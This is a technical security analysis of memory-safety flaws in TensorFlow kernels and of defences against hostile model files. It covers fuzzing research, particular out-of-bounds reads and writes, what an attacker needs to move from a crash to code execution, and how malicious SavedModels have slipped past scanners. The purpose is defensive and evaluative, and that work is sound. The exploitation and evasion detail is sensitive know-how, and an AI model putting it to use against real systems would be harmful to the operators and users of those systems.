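The attack can work only if the service passes on a tensor with a zero dimension and the model's signature leaves that dimension open. A service that accepts image or scan files and resizes them itself would probably never pass on such a tensor. If the signature requires 32 points in each direction, TensorFlow can reject the input before the layer runs.

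The demonstration isn't a complete test of a deployed model, either. It runs the valid input through Keras's `predict` method, which uses a graph, but passes the bad input to the model directly, which normally means eager mode. A stored graph would probably crash too, because shape inference can't detect a zero in a dimension left unspecified, and the missing check was in the kernel, which both modes use.

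### Forty-eight flaws sorted by route

The 27 flaws that the project fixed in version 2.11.0 and the 21 it fixed in 2.12.0 make a convenient sample because GitLab has short descriptions of nearly all of them. GitLab has two entries with identical text about Grappler and none for the heap overflow in QuantizeAndDequantizeV2, which is in the project's list. GitLab probably attached the Grappler text to that flaw by mistake, so the flaw is classified here by its title in the project's list.

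The table sorts each flaw by the easiest plausible route for an attacker. A flaw counts as "user data" if an ordinary application might take the bad value from a user. It counts as "model file" if an attacker would normally have to choose the operations, attributes or internal tensors. The sorting relies on descriptions and titles, not on tests with real models.

| Route | Fixed in 2.11.0 | Fixed in 2.12.0 | Total |
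|---|---|---|---|
| User data in an honest model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model file | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Python caller only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| TensorFlow Lite model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Developer tool | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The flaws triggered by user data are in the candidate sampler, the handling of animated GIFs and Convolution3DTranspose. A model's author could probably trigger them too by storing the bad data in the graph.

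Three of the flaws are reachable only from Python. Two are in the connecting code, and the third is a CHECK failure in TensorListScatter, which the advisory describes as an eager-mode case of an earlier flaw. At least 15 of the 48 descriptions mention `tf.raw_ops`, but most of those flaws are in kernels that a graph can also call, so the way someone demonstrated a flaw doesn't reliably show who could exploit it.

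The figure of 36 for model files is an upper estimate. At least six of the 36 depend on an argument with the wrong rank, which shape inference might reject. They are SobolSample, TensorListResize, SdcaOptimizer, SparseMatrixNNZ, LookupTableImportV2 and the function that generates bounding-box proposals. Seven of the 36 need a particular setup: five involve XLA, TensorFlow's compiler; one needs Intel's MKL mathematics library; and one, the bounding-box function, needs a GPU.

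Leaving out both groups and counting the bounding-box function only once removes 12 flaws and leaves 24. Shape functions may also block some of these 24. Others look much easier to reach because the bad value is an attribute in the file, such as the pooling ratio in fractional pooling or the number of values that Print should display.

Three cases are unclear. TensorFlow may reject an operation with the wrong number of inputs when it builds a graph. The missing container for temporary data in TensorArrayConcatV2 may occur only in eager mode. Printing a Boolean tensor that contains a value other than true or false is undefined behaviour, which GitLab describes mainly as a problem for fuzzers and similar testing tools.

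The boundary between user data and model files is also uncertain. SparseSparseMaximum, which compares two sparse tensors, and EditDistance, which measures how much two sequences differ, are both classed under model files here. But an application that let users send sparse tensors directly could expose these operators to attack even if its model were benign.

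## How many of the flaws do more than crash the process?

Probably only a minority of the flaws do more than crash the process. Christou and colleagues used IvySyn to produce 86 working demonstrations of crashes in TensorFlow kernels. In 8 of them, or about 9%, the kernel accessed memory in a way that an attacker might be able to use for something worse. The other 78 only stopped the process. But the 9% depends heavily on how IvySyn searches, and several of the worst published flaws are of kinds it can't find.

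### How IvySyn gets inside a kernel

A kernel is hard to test alone because its `Compute` method needs a fully prepared context object, and other parts of TensorFlow must already be running. IvySyn gets this setup from tests that TensorFlow's developers already wrote.

It first scans the source code for C++ classes that inherit from `OpKernel`, TensorFlow's base class for kernels, and have their own `Compute` method. It renames each original method and puts a wrapper in its place. Then it runs the developers' tests, which are mostly ordinary Python programs. When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, the wrapper repeatedly calls the original kernel with altered versions of the test's arguments, then calls it with the unaltered ones so that the test can continue.

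If the kernel crashes, the test crashes with it. IvySyn therefore numbers every combination of inputs and writes the current number to a log before each call, so the last number in the log identifies the inputs that caused the crash. A separate process restarts the test until it finishes normally. The wrappers skip any kernel that IvySyn has already fuzzed.

The method works only if each call is independent of earlier calls. IvySyn leaves out kernels that share data with other parts of the program, such as those that use locks.

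### Choosing bad inputs

Random bytes would rarely get past a kernel's type checks. C++ code declares the type of every argument, so IvySyn can read the types and prepare a pool of awkward values for each. Christou and colleagues chose the values after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and a set of PyTorch bug reports. For tensors, the pool includes:

- random dimension sizes, including zero
- very large positive and negative numbers
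- empty shapes
- up to 15 dimensions.

IvySyn also adds the test's original arguments to the pools, so some combinations are the original tensors in the wrong order. Unlike many fuzzers, it doesn't track which lines of code an input reaches. It tries combinations until the kernel crashes, the combinations run out, 20 minutes pass or the process exceeds 16 GB of memory.

### From a crash to a Python program

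A crash inside a wrapper proves that a kernel mishandles certain arguments, but not that anyone can pass it those arguments from outside. To test this, IvySyn writes a short Python program for each crash. It rebuilds the logged tensors in Python, finds the binding that leads to the kernel, and calls that binding with them. TensorFlow creates the list of bindings and kernels when it starts, so IvySyn only has to record it. IvySyn then runs the program and notes which signal the operating system sends.

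In a 2023 talk, Christou and colleagues demonstrated a crash in SparseFillEmptyRows, an operation that puts a default value in the empty rows of a sparse tensor. The crash report lists four tensors, one of them an empty table of positions. The generated program creates the same four tensors and passes them to the raw operation, and Python crashes with a segmentation fault.

### What IvySyn found

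| | TensorFlow 2.6 | PyTorch 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels wrapped | 539 | 901 |
| Kernels that the tests reached | 412 | 747 |
| Kernels that crashed | 103 | 81 |
| Working Python demonstrations | 86 | 49 |

TensorFlow had 669 kernels of the kind IvySyn tests. IvySyn left out 80 because they share data and 50 for other reasons, such as an empty `Compute` method. The developers' tests never reached another 127.

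IvySyn crashed 103 TensorFlow kernels, a quarter of those it fuzzed, but failed to produce a demonstration for 17 of them. Eight of the 17 had no usable Python binding, five needed complicated lists as arguments, and four didn't crash in the prebuilt version of TensorFlow that most people install. A crash can therefore depend on how the library was compiled.

Of the 61 new vulnerabilities that TensorFlow's and PyTorch's developers confirmed and fixed, 39 received CVEs, 22 for aborts and 17 for bad memory accesses. The 22 aborts must all have been in TensorFlow, because none of the PyTorch demonstrations caused an abort.

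### How thorough the search was

Christou and colleagues compared IvySyn with two other fuzzers to see what it missed. If it had found only the easiest crashes, its figures would be a poor guide to the rest.

Google's Atheris fuzzer measures which code each input reaches and favours inputs that reach new code. It needs a helper program to call a TensorFlow function, so the researchers used IvySyn to generate two versions of these helpers. In Atheris+, the fuzzer has to discover the argument types itself, while in Atheris++ IvySyn supplies them. Each tool ran five times on the same 308 TensorFlow kernels.

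| Fuzzer | Crashes in a typical run (median) | Different crashes in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| IvySyn | 71 | 80 |
| Atheris++ | 59 | 64 |
| Atheris+ | 35 | 47 |

IvySyn took about nine hours per run, and Atheris++ took about 85. Knowing the types explains much of IvySyn's lead over the ordinary Atheris, since Atheris++ closed most of the gap. IvySyn missed seven of the 87 crashes that the three tools found together. Four required an argument of the wrong type, which IvySyn never passes, and three required values outside its pools.

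DocTer uses descriptions of each function's valid arguments, which human experts have to help write. The researchers reused existing descriptions for 125 TensorFlow kernels and ran both tools ten times. IvySyn demonstrated a median of 15 crashes per run and DocTer 12. Across all the runs, the two tools demonstrated 26 different crashes. IvySyn found 19 of them and DocTer 16, with nine found by both. IvySyn's share of the total was much smaller than in the comparison with Atheris.

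Christou and colleagues give two main reasons why IvySyn missed the seven. IvySyn fills a whole tensor with one repeated value, whereas DocTer uses random values. DocTer also changes attributes, which IvySyn doesn't do because a kernel receives them before `Compute` runs.

The ranking was the same on PyTorch. The median was 23 crashes for IvySyn, 17 for Atheris++ and 8 for Atheris+. In the other comparison, the median was 11 demonstrations for IvySyn and 7 for DocTer.

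### Sorting the crashes

The table shows how the 86 TensorFlow demonstrations ended and which input change caused each crash. The IvySyn paper's text mixes up the signals for extreme values, so these figures come from the paper's table, whose columns add up to the right totals.

| Change to the inputs | Abort | Arithmetic fault | Bad memory access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dimension sizes | 10 | 3 | 21 | 34 |
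| Extreme values | 22 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Original arguments in a different order | 17 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Empty shape | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Many dimensions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 56 | 4 | 26 | 86 |

Random dimension sizes accounted for 21 of the 26 bad memory accesses, as one would expect if most kernels fail because they don't compare sizes. Extreme values usually ended in an abort.

Aborts and arithmetic faults only stop the process, so Christou and colleagues ran AddressSanitizer on just the 26 bad accesses:

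- 18 were null dereferences, 15 of them reads and 3 writes.
- 6 were reads from an address that the attacker can influence.
- 1 was a write to such an address.
- 1 was a write past the end of a heap buffer.

The last three groups make up the eight more dangerous crashes. Only two of the eight are writes, and an attacker who wants to take over the process usually needs a write.

PyTorch looks much worse at first in the same analysis. Its 49 demonstrations were 16 arithmetic faults and 33 bad memory accesses. AddressSanitizer couldn't examine four of the bad accesses because they occurred on a GPU. Of the other 29, ten were null dereferences and 19 were more dangerous. Those 19 make up 39% of the 49 demonstrations.

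IvySyn found a dangerous crash in 8 of 412 TensorFlow kernels (1.9%) and 19 of 747 PyTorch kernels (2.5%), so the two libraries are close when counted by kernel instead of by crash. TensorFlow's share of dangerous crashes is low partly because its total includes so many harmless ones, especially CHECK failures. Some of those checks probably stop the process just before it would access the wrong memory.

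### Why the share among the advisories is probably higher

IvySyn stops fuzzing a kernel after its first crash. If that crash is an abort, IvySyn misses any worse flaw further down in the same kernel.

The researchers also seem to have used AddressSanitizer only to classify crashes they had already found, not during the search. The search was therefore more likely to find aborts and null dereferences than short out-of-bounds reads or reads of leftover memory, which seldom cause a crash.

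Other counts give a higher share. In 82 (22%) of the 370 advisory titles from 2021 and 2022, the first failure named is an out-of-bounds access, a use after free or a similar error. GitLab describes 21 flaws fixed in TensorFlow 2.12.0, and six of them (29%) are out-of-bounds reads or writes, heap overflows or a double free. Two of those six are among the flaws that users would most want to know about. Most of the other 15 are null dereferences and arithmetic faults.

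These counts are broader than IvySyn's because they include any bad access, even a short read whose result nobody sees. Probably fewer than a quarter of the advisories, therefore, describe flaws that would help an attacker do more than crash the process. A more precise estimate is hard to make without examining each kernel.

### Reading memory through ImmutableConst

ImmutableConst creates a tensor from the contents of a named memory region, which can be a file. In November 2021 the TensorFlow project announced that someone could make the operator read arbitrary memory (TFSA-2021-170).

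According to CIRCL's *CVE-2021-41227* (2021), TensorFlow's string class has a special case for strings in memory-mapped files, and the operation didn't support it. A TensorFlow string is a small record that may contain the memory address of its text. If TensorFlow treats raw bytes as such records, whoever chose the bytes also chooses which address it reads.

This flaw is more useful to an attacker than most out-of-bounds reads because the memory contents become the elements of an output tensor, which the rest of the graph can use or return. An ordinary out-of-bounds read exposes whatever lies next to a buffer, which the kernel might use only in a calculation.

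IvySyn could not have found the flaw, because ImmutableConst has no input tensors. Its data type, shape and region name are attributes.

### Writing outside a buffer

IvySyn found an out-of-bounds write in EditDistance. The kernel uses row-major arithmetic to work out where to store each result. It checked that the position wasn't too high, but not whether it was negative.

For an output table with three rows and three columns, the valid positions are 0 to 8. A row index of −2 and a column index of 1 give

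position = 3 × (−2) + 1 = −5.

The kernel accepted −5 because it is less than 9, and wrote before the start of the table. The fix adds a check that the index is not negative. Christou and colleagues call this a controlled write because the attacker, by choosing the indices, decides where the kernel writes.

The kernel for CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE, a TensorFlow Lite operation, worked incorrectly even with sensible arguments. After the main calculation, it adds a bias to the result, one number per output channel. According to the CVE Program's *Buffer overflow in `CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE` on TFLite* (2022), the kernel then moved forward by the number of input channels instead of the number of output channels.

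Suppose the output has 100 points with two channels each, or 200 values, and the input has eight channels. The kernel should advance two values per point but advances eight. It reaches the end of the buffer after 25 points and handles the other 75 outside it, the last starting at position 792. The model's author sets the bias values and the number of channels, and so has considerable control over what the kernel writes and how far past the buffer it writes.

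The flaw was in TensorFlow Lite's reference kernel, a plain version of the code. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-41894 Detail*, the attack works only if the program has been set up to use the reference kernels.

### The advisories that mention remote code execution

GitLab mentions remote code execution in two of its summaries of the flaws fixed in versions 2.11.0 and 2.12.0. In remote code execution, an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine over a network.

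One flaw occurs when fractional pooling receives an illegal `pooling_ratio`, an attribute that later turned out to cause a double free as well. The CVE Program's *FractionalMaxPool and FractionalAVGPool heap out-of-bounds acess in Tensorflow* (2022) describes access to heap memory outside the user's control, "leading to a crash or remote code execution", and classifies the flaw as both an out-of-bounds write and an out-of-bounds read. Code execution is at least conceivable because a write can change data that the program relies on.

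The other is harder to believe. The CVE Program's *TensorFlow vulnerable to heap out-of-buffer read in the QuantizeAndDequantize operation* (2023) has almost the same sentence about heap memory and remote code execution, but its title mentions only a read. Fluid Attacks, a security company, gives the cause in its copy of the advisory, *CVE-2023-25668 tensorflow*. The `axis` attribute selects one of the input's dimensions, and if it is larger than the number of dimensions, TensorFlow looks up a dimension that doesn't exist. The function named in that copy is part of shape inference, so this flaw is close to the ReverseSequence flaw, in which a negative number had the same effect.

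An invalid read alone doesn't normally let an attacker run code, though it can help one who also has an invalid write. Neither CVE record shows how an attacker would use the invalid access to run code. Their shared wording may be a stock phrase for heap errors.

Both flaws depend on attributes, so IvySyn would have missed them too. Of the five severe cases in this section, EditDistance is the only one it could have detected.

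### What an attacker still needs after a bad write

Suppose a kernel writes outside its buffer. Several things still have to go right before the attacker controls the process.

To take control, an attacker needs the write to change something like a stored function address, and the program must then use that address. Much of the memory around a tensor may belong to other tensors, and changing those only produces wrong numbers. Christou and colleagues note that an attacker might carefully arrange the heap so that a useful object lies next to the vulnerable buffer.

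The attacker also needs some control over the value written. In EditDistance, the kernel writes the distance between two sequences, so the attacker can influence the value only by choosing the sequences. It may be hard to produce an address this way, because an address is a large and specific number. The bias in CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE is more flexible because the model's author can set it directly, although the kernel adds it to whatever is already in memory.

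The attacker also has to know which address to write. Modern operating systems load a program's code and data at different places each time it starts, so the attacker usually has to learn the current layout first. A flaw that returns memory contents, as the one in ImmutableConst did, can reveal it. Processors and operating systems also normally prevent data from running as code, so the attacker has to reuse instructions already in the program. The attacker has to do all this before the damaged memory crashes the process.

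An attacker who writes the model has far more control over how memory is arranged than one who can only send it data, such as a picture. The model's graph can create tensors of many sizes, run operations in a chosen order and pass the result of one to the next. However, TensorFlow can run several ready nodes at once, which makes the arrangement less predictable.

Christou and colleagues don't carry the EditDistance attack through to running code. Their Python program for it ends in a crash.

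### Signs of real attacks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds an assessment to many CVE records. It marks exploitation as "none", "poc" (a public proof of concept exists) or "active", and rates how much control a successful attack would give an attacker. It rated four of the flaws in February and April 2025.

| Flaw | Exploitation | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|
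| EditDistance | poc | partial |
| CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE | poc | total |
| Fractional pooling | poc | total |
| QuantizeAndDequantize | none | total |

CISA doesn't mark any of the four as active. The label "poc" may refer only to the short programs in TensorFlow's advisories, which typically show a crash. NVD, for example, tags the project's own advisory for CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE as "Exploit". The labels aren't entirely consistent, since the advisory for QuantizeAndDequantize also includes example code.

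Another source of evidence is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 18 November 2026, its estimate for the ImmutableConst flaw was 0.24%, lower than for about 85% of the CVEs it covers. Shodan, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, lists about 1.2% for the fractional pooling flaw in *Vulnerability Details CVE-2022-41900*. Fluid Attacks lists about 1.5% for the QuantizeAndDequantize flaw.

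These flaws don't appear to be popular targets, but this kind of evidence is more likely to reveal attacks on web servers and network equipment, where many defenders watch the traffic. An attack hidden in a model file might affect only one company, and a failed attempt would look like an ordinary TensorFlow crash.

### Why similar crashes score 4.8, 5.5 and 7.5

Severity scores vary widely even when the effect is the same, so they are a poor guide to which flaws are dangerous. TensorListConcat, which joins a list of tensors, crashed if its `element_shape` argument was empty. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-957* (2026) gives this flaw 4.8, while *CVE-2022-41891*, from Croatia's national incident-response team, CERT.hr, gives it 7.5. A null dereference caused by missing support for quantized types, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-950* (2026), gets 5.5.

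All three scores assume that the flaw has a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. In version 3.1 of CVSS, that contributes 3.6 points. The rest comes from how easily an attacker can reach the flaw:

ease of attack = 8.22 × route × difficulty × privileges × user action

For example, a network route counts as 0.85 and a local one as 0.55. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place.

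| Flaw | Route | Difficulty | Privileges needed | Someone else must act | Ease of attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorListConcat, lower score | network (0.85) | high (0.44) | low (0.62) | yes (0.62) | 1.18 | 4.8 |
| Missing quantized types | local (0.55) | low (0.77) | low (0.62) | no (0.85) | 1.83 | 5.5 |
| TensorListConcat, higher score | network (0.85) | low (0.77) | none (0.85) | no (0.85) | 3.89 | 7.5 |

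Each row fits a different way of using TensorFlow, and the library's code doesn't determine which one applies. In the first, an attacker might send a crafted model and wait for a victim to run it. In the second, the attacker already has an account on the machine and calls the function there. In the third, a public service passes anyone's request straight to the kernel.

The same choice explains the gap between the two scores for the fractional pooling flaw. GitHub, which assigned the CVE, scored it 7.1, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2022-41900* lists 9.8. Both scores use the highest ratings for impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. They differ by 2.7 points because their ratings for ease of attack differ, and the same differences produce the same gap for TensorListConcat.

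Scorers also disagree about a flaw's effects. In the CVE Program's *Division by zero in `Conv3D`* (2021), GitHub scored the flaw 2.5, rating it as a difficult local attack with a low impact on availability. OSV's *CVE-2021-29517* (2021) gives the same flaw 5.5, rating the attack as easy and its impact as high. For ImmutableConst, CIRCL lists a score of 6.6 from GitHub and 5.5 from NVD. NVD counted only the loss of confidentiality, whereas GitHub assumed that the flaw could also slightly affect integrity and availability.

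CVSS scores can wrongly rank a controlled write below a crash. The CVE Program's *Segfault and Out-of-bounds Write write due to incomplete validation in TensorFlow* (2022) gives the controlled write in EditDistance 7.1, because the score is based on a local attacker, while the TensorListConcat crash gets 7.5. Christou and colleagues describe the EditDistance flaw as critical, but 7.1 is only "high" on the CVSS scale.

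The separate ratings for confidentiality and integrity are more informative than the total score, but they can also mislead. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1953* (2026) covers an out-of-bounds access in tfg-translate, a developer tool for converting graphs. The flaw is rated 7.5, as a network attack that needs no account and affects only availability. But an out-of-bounds access can do more than stop a process, and a developer would normally run such a tool on their own machine.

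## Does blocking file and network operations make a model safe?

Blocking file and network operations prevents the easiest attacks, but it doesn't make an untrusted model safe. Faulty kernels can still corrupt memory, and an attacker who uses this to run machine code can open files and network connections without any TensorFlow operation. Blocking also gives attackers more reason to look for memory flaws, which may be their only way in once a graph can no longer write files.

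### The argument that a flaw adds nothing

The TensorFlow project's case for excluding flaws that only a model's author can trigger amounts to this:

1. A graph can contain operations that read files, write files and use the network.
2. These operations have all the permissions of the TensorFlow process.
3. An attacker with those permissions can already do whatever a memory flaw would make possible.
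4. A memory flaw therefore gives the author of a hostile graph nothing new.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of a standard installation. In an older version of its policy, TensorFlow warned that running a graph could start additional processes. According to *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*, a warning from the software security company JFrog, a model can use a single file-writing operation to add the attacker's key to the file that lists who may log in to the machine remotely. The attacker can then log in like any other user.

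Premise 3 is weaker because it depends on the machine. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2026) describe a model that downloads malicious code and saves it on the victim's disk. They had no operation that would run the code directly, so they suggest adding it to a script that the victim's command shell runs later. This fails if the TensorFlow process can't change that script, or if nobody opens a shell on the server. Their demonstration also passes data through a Python function, which a SavedModel doesn't store, so it probably wouldn't work unchanged on another computer. Other researchers' attacks, in *My model is malware to you*, go further and include running arbitrary code and opening a shell.

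An out-of-bounds read might also expose data that an attacker couldn't get by reading every file the process can access. A server's memory may contain another customer's request, or a password that the server never writes to disk.

The conclusion therefore follows only if the graph can use file and network operations and if they are useful on that particular machine.

### Four deployments

In all four deployments below, a hostile model can return false results and use up memory or processor time. The table lists what else it can do.

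| Deployment | Without a memory flaw | What a memory flaw could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server that loads any model | read and write files, use the network | little, mainly data held in memory |
| Server that rejects graphs with file or network operations | nothing more, unless the filter misses an operation | data in memory, and possibly files and the network |
| Build with only selected kernels | nothing more, if no file or network operation remains | the same, but only through flaws in the remaining code |
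| Sandboxed process without files or network | nothing more | control of the process, and a chance to attack the sandbox |

On an ordinary server, the project's argument mostly holds. An extreme case is `tf.train.Server`, which TensorFlow uses to spread a computation over several machines. The project warns that this server accepts connections from anywhere and runs the graphs it receives without checks. Anyone who can reach it over the network can already run code with its permissions, so they would gain little from a faulty pooling kernel. A memory flaw might still help an attacker avoid detection, since a graph of convolutions and pooling has no operation that a scanner would flag.

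A server that rejects graphs with file or network operations must first recognise those operations, and their names often don't show what they can do. Nabeel and Starov had an AI agent search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for functions that a saved model keeps and that can reach files or a network, then checked the results by hand. They found, for example, a printing operation that can append text to a file and a debugging operation that can send data to another computer. *My model is malware to you* reports a similar search of version 2.15.0, which found 1,083 functions that survive saving. The researchers used 20 of them in attacks, none of which were detected by the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub or by the scanning tool ModelScan.

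Blocking operations by name also rejects legitimate models. JFrog points out that many models have good reason to use the ReadFile operation, for example to load an input from a user-supplied path. A filter could instead allow certain paths, but some paths aren't determined until the model runs.

A hostile model could also attack the computer that scans it. JFrog's sample script loads a model with `tf.saved_model.load` before listing its file operations, and loading runs shape functions and initialisers. The script checks only the functions behind the model's signatures, so it would miss a file operation in an initialiser. JFrog's own service extracts and decompiles models, which is more thorough. A safer scanner would read the records in saved_model.pb without rebuilding the graph in TensorFlow.

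Even if a filter catches every file and network operation, the TensorFlow process keeps its permissions, because the filter only changes which graphs the process runs. If an attacker uses an out-of-bounds write to run machine code, that code can use those permissions to open files and network connections directly.

This attack is still difficult, and only a minority of the published flaws seem suited to it. Flaws that just crash the process add much less risk, since a malicious model can exhaust the server's memory without them. They matter mainly where limits on memory and running time would otherwise contain the model.

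Compiling TensorFlow with only selected kernels is a stricter form of filtering. A graph that includes an omitted operation fails to load, so nobody has to check each new model for dangerous operations. This also removes any flaws in the omitted kernels. But legitimate models need the remaining kernels, and a flaw in one of them could add as much to what an attacker can do as it would on the filtered server.

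Such a build may also contain code that isn't in its list of operations. It needs ordinary file-opening code to load models, and an attacker who has taken over the process can use that code. Android's *Simplify (compile-time) selective registration*, a note on a change to TensorFlow's source code, describes a combination of settings that makes a kernel unavailable to graphs but probably leaves it in the compiled program.

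In a sandbox without file or network access, the operating system blocks forbidden system calls from both TensorFlow operations and an attacker's machine code. This removes most of what an attacker could gain from a memory flaw on a server that already filters out file and network operations. The attacker can still reach whatever is inside the process, including other people's requests, and can try to break out of the sandbox, which would be much harder with TensorFlow operations alone.

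### Why a list of permitted operations isn't enough

A server could accept only graphs made of approved operations, instead of blocking operations known to be dangerous. This prevents hidden file access, as long as someone has examined each approved operation. It protects much less against memory flaws, because most of those were in operations that almost any list would permit. Convolution, pooling, transposed convolution and batch normalisation all had them, and a server that excluded these operations would reject most image models.

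Looking for non-standard operators doesn't help much either. A scanner from Palo Alto Networks reports any SavedModel that uses one, since an attacker could have written the operator's code. But the operators in TensorFlow's advisories were part of TensorFlow itself.

The danger was in the arguments, such as the illegal ratio in fractional pooling. A stricter list could include rules about arguments. A scanner could enforce a rule for the pooling ratio, which is an attribute in the file, and could compare the shapes of stored constants. But it couldn't check anything that doesn't exist until the model runs, such as the word IDs a user sends to a candidate sampler or a shape the graph computes.

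Even for attributes, the rule writer has to identify the condition that the kernel's programmer forgot to check. Anyone who knows that condition could add the check to the kernel, where it would protect every user.

Web browsers provide a practical test of a permitted-operation list. The W3C standard *Web Neural Network API* (WebNN) lets a web page build a neural network and run it on the visitor's hardware. Any website might use it, so browser makers have to assume that some of these networks are hostile. The standard has fewer than 100 operators, including convolution, transposed convolution, pooling and transpose, and none of them opens a file or contacts a server.

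WebNN also fixes the input shapes of every operation once a page has built its graph. The browser refuses to run the graph on a tensor whose type or shape differs from what the page declared. A shared test suite for browsers, web-platform-tests, checks such rules, including that matrix multiplication rejects a tensor of rank below 2. In *webnn*, Dai proposed another test for Chromium, the open-source project on which Google Chrome is based. The test builds a graph of convolutions that would cause an overflow and requires the browser to refuse it.

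These restrictions don't cover the values inside tensors. WebNN's gather and scatter operators use the numbers in one tensor as positions in another, and those numbers may not be available until the graph runs. W3C leaves runtime bounds checks to each browser maker. Its specification still contains a reminder to document which operations are susceptible to out-of-bounds access.

Chrome has had serious memory flaws in WebML, its label for its web machine-learning code, despite the restrictions. Tenable's *CVE-2026-8509* (2026) describes a heap buffer overflow that a malicious page could use to run arbitrary code "inside a sandbox". Chromium's developers rated the flaw critical, and according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 148 Update Patches Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google paid $43,000 to the person who reported it. FreeBSD's reprint of Google's fixes for an earlier release lists three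 more heap overflows and an integer overflow in WebML. Google rated two of those four critical.

Some of the code involved in CVE-2026-8509 may be TensorFlow's, since WebNN Docs' *Browser Compatibility* lists TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, as the default way to run WebNN graphs on Linux and ChromeOS. But Google hadn't published the cause when SecurityWeek reported on the flaw, and the mistake may be in Chrome's own code. The case is therefore weak evidence about TensorFlow's kernels, but much better evidence that limiting a model to a list of operators doesn't make it safe, because an attacker could run code even though no operator on the list could open a file.

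A restricted file format can also fail for other reasons. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats people use to share models. SavedModel allows arbitrary code execution by design, whereas ONNX, a cross-framework format, limits models to predefined operators. The researchers also examined loading methods that their developers promote as secure, including the "safe mode" of Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. They found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model run arbitrary code, and concluded that a file format can't guarantee safe loading.

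### What the defences stop

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching | flaws that the project has repaired | flaws without a fix | testing and installing each release |
| Fewer compiled kernels | flaws in the kernels left out | flaws in the kernels that models need | a new build for each new operation |
| Shape limits | empty, mismatched or oversized inputs | bad attributes, bad indices and shapes that the graph computes | some legitimate inputs fail |
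| Bounds-checked C++ | out-of-bounds accesses, by turning them into errors or crashes | use after free, leftover data in memory | slower inner loops |
| Separate processes with restart | crashes that would affect every customer | silent errors and repeated crashes | more memory, and delays after a crash |
| Sandbox | access to files and the network | damage inside the process | setup, and slower requests to the operating system |

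Patching has the most direct evidence behind it, because each repair adds a check for a known mistake. But TensorFlow generally groups security fixes into quarterly releases, so users may have to wait for a fix, and the details of a flaw can become public before it arrives. When *GPU-Fuzz* was published, developers had acknowledged several, but not all, of the bugs it had reported through detailed issues in the frameworks' official code repositories. Patching one kernel can also leave similar mistakes in neighbouring ones, as happened with batch normalisation and fractional pooling.

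Removing a kernel protects against any undiscovered flaws in its code. Google's *Reduce LiteRT binary size* explains how to do this for LiteRT. A developer lists the models that an app needs, and the build tool includes only the kernels those models use.

The saving shrinks if a model needs operations outside LiteRT's built-in set, because, according to TensorFlow, these require the core TensorFlow runtime. SPICE, a model that detects musical pitch, needs a library of 421,826 bytes and a second one for the extra operations, which is more than five times as large at 2,298,630 bytes.

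Google offers selective builds to save space, and its figures don't measure their effect on security. Still, most of the advisories concern kernels, so leaving out most kernels should remove many flaws. The approach suits an app with a few fixed models, but a company that runs customers' models can't know in advance which kernels those models will need.

Shape limits take little computation to enforce, since checking a request means comparing a few numbers. A fixed input size would have protected the three-dimensional scan model, and a limit on the total number of values would have prevented the overflow in the GIF decoder. To apply that limit to a GIF, however, a service would need another program to read the untrusted file and count its frames before TensorFlow decoded it.

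Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* recommends reading complex formats such as images and video in a sandboxed process and then passing simple, validated data to the model. It also tells developers not to rely on a model to clean up data, and to assume that an attacker who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. If one model feeds another, the same limits must apply to the data passed between them.

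Bounds-checked C++ would catch errors that shape limits miss, such as a bad word number in a candidate sampler, because it compares each index with the end of the array when the program uses that index. TensorFlow already checks some arrays this way, apparently including the one in the Grappler flaw that GitLab called a write primitive.

Checks slow a kernel most in its inner loops, but the faulty code for ReverseSequence and QuantizeAndDequantize looks up a dimension only a few times per call, so a check there would add almost no run time.

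AddressSanitizer roughly halves a program's speed, which gives an idea of the most that runtime memory checks might slow TensorFlow. Checking only array indices should slow it less but would also miss more errors. Kernels often use plain pointers, which have no recorded length to check against, and GPU code needs its own checks. The evidence that runtime checks would work across TensorFlow is therefore mostly indirect.

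Giving each customer a separate process limits the damage from crashes, the most common kind of failure. A crash then affects only one customer, and a monitor can restart the process. The operating system also gives each process its own memory, so an out-of-bounds read in one can't directly reach another's data. TensorFlow's usual model server instead runs the graphs of several models in parallel in one process.

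Running separate processes uses more memory, because each one needs its own working copy of the library and the model. Restarting a process loses its requests in progress and means loading the model again. If the flaw is in an initialiser, reloading the same crafted model will crash the process again, so the monitor needs a limit on restarts. An attacker can usually resend a bad request, so the service also needs rate limits.

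Restarting doesn't help with errors that don't cause a crash, and most of the bugs reported in *GPU-Fuzz* were silent memory errors. Sharing a GPU weakens the separation further. TensorFlow cites research suggesting that one process might learn another's data by observing a shared GPU, and warns that bugs in the GPU might let an attacker leave malicious code running on it.

A sandbox limits the damage after the other defences have failed. Chromium's developers follow a "rule of 2", which says code should do no more than two of three things: handle untrustworthy input, use a memory-unsafe language, and run with high privileges. An ordinary TensorFlow server that loads strangers' models does all three. Rewriting the kernels in another language would take years, so lowering the server's privileges is the easiest change.

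People often consider two sandboxes for this, nsjail and gVisor. The older TensorFlow policy recommended nsjail, which uses Linux features to restrict what a process can see and request. The requests it permits still go to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where a hijacked process could try to exploit a flaw. gVisor handles most requests in its own layer, so fewer reach the Linux kernel. Reducing this exposure is gVisor's main design goal, according to its *Security Model*.

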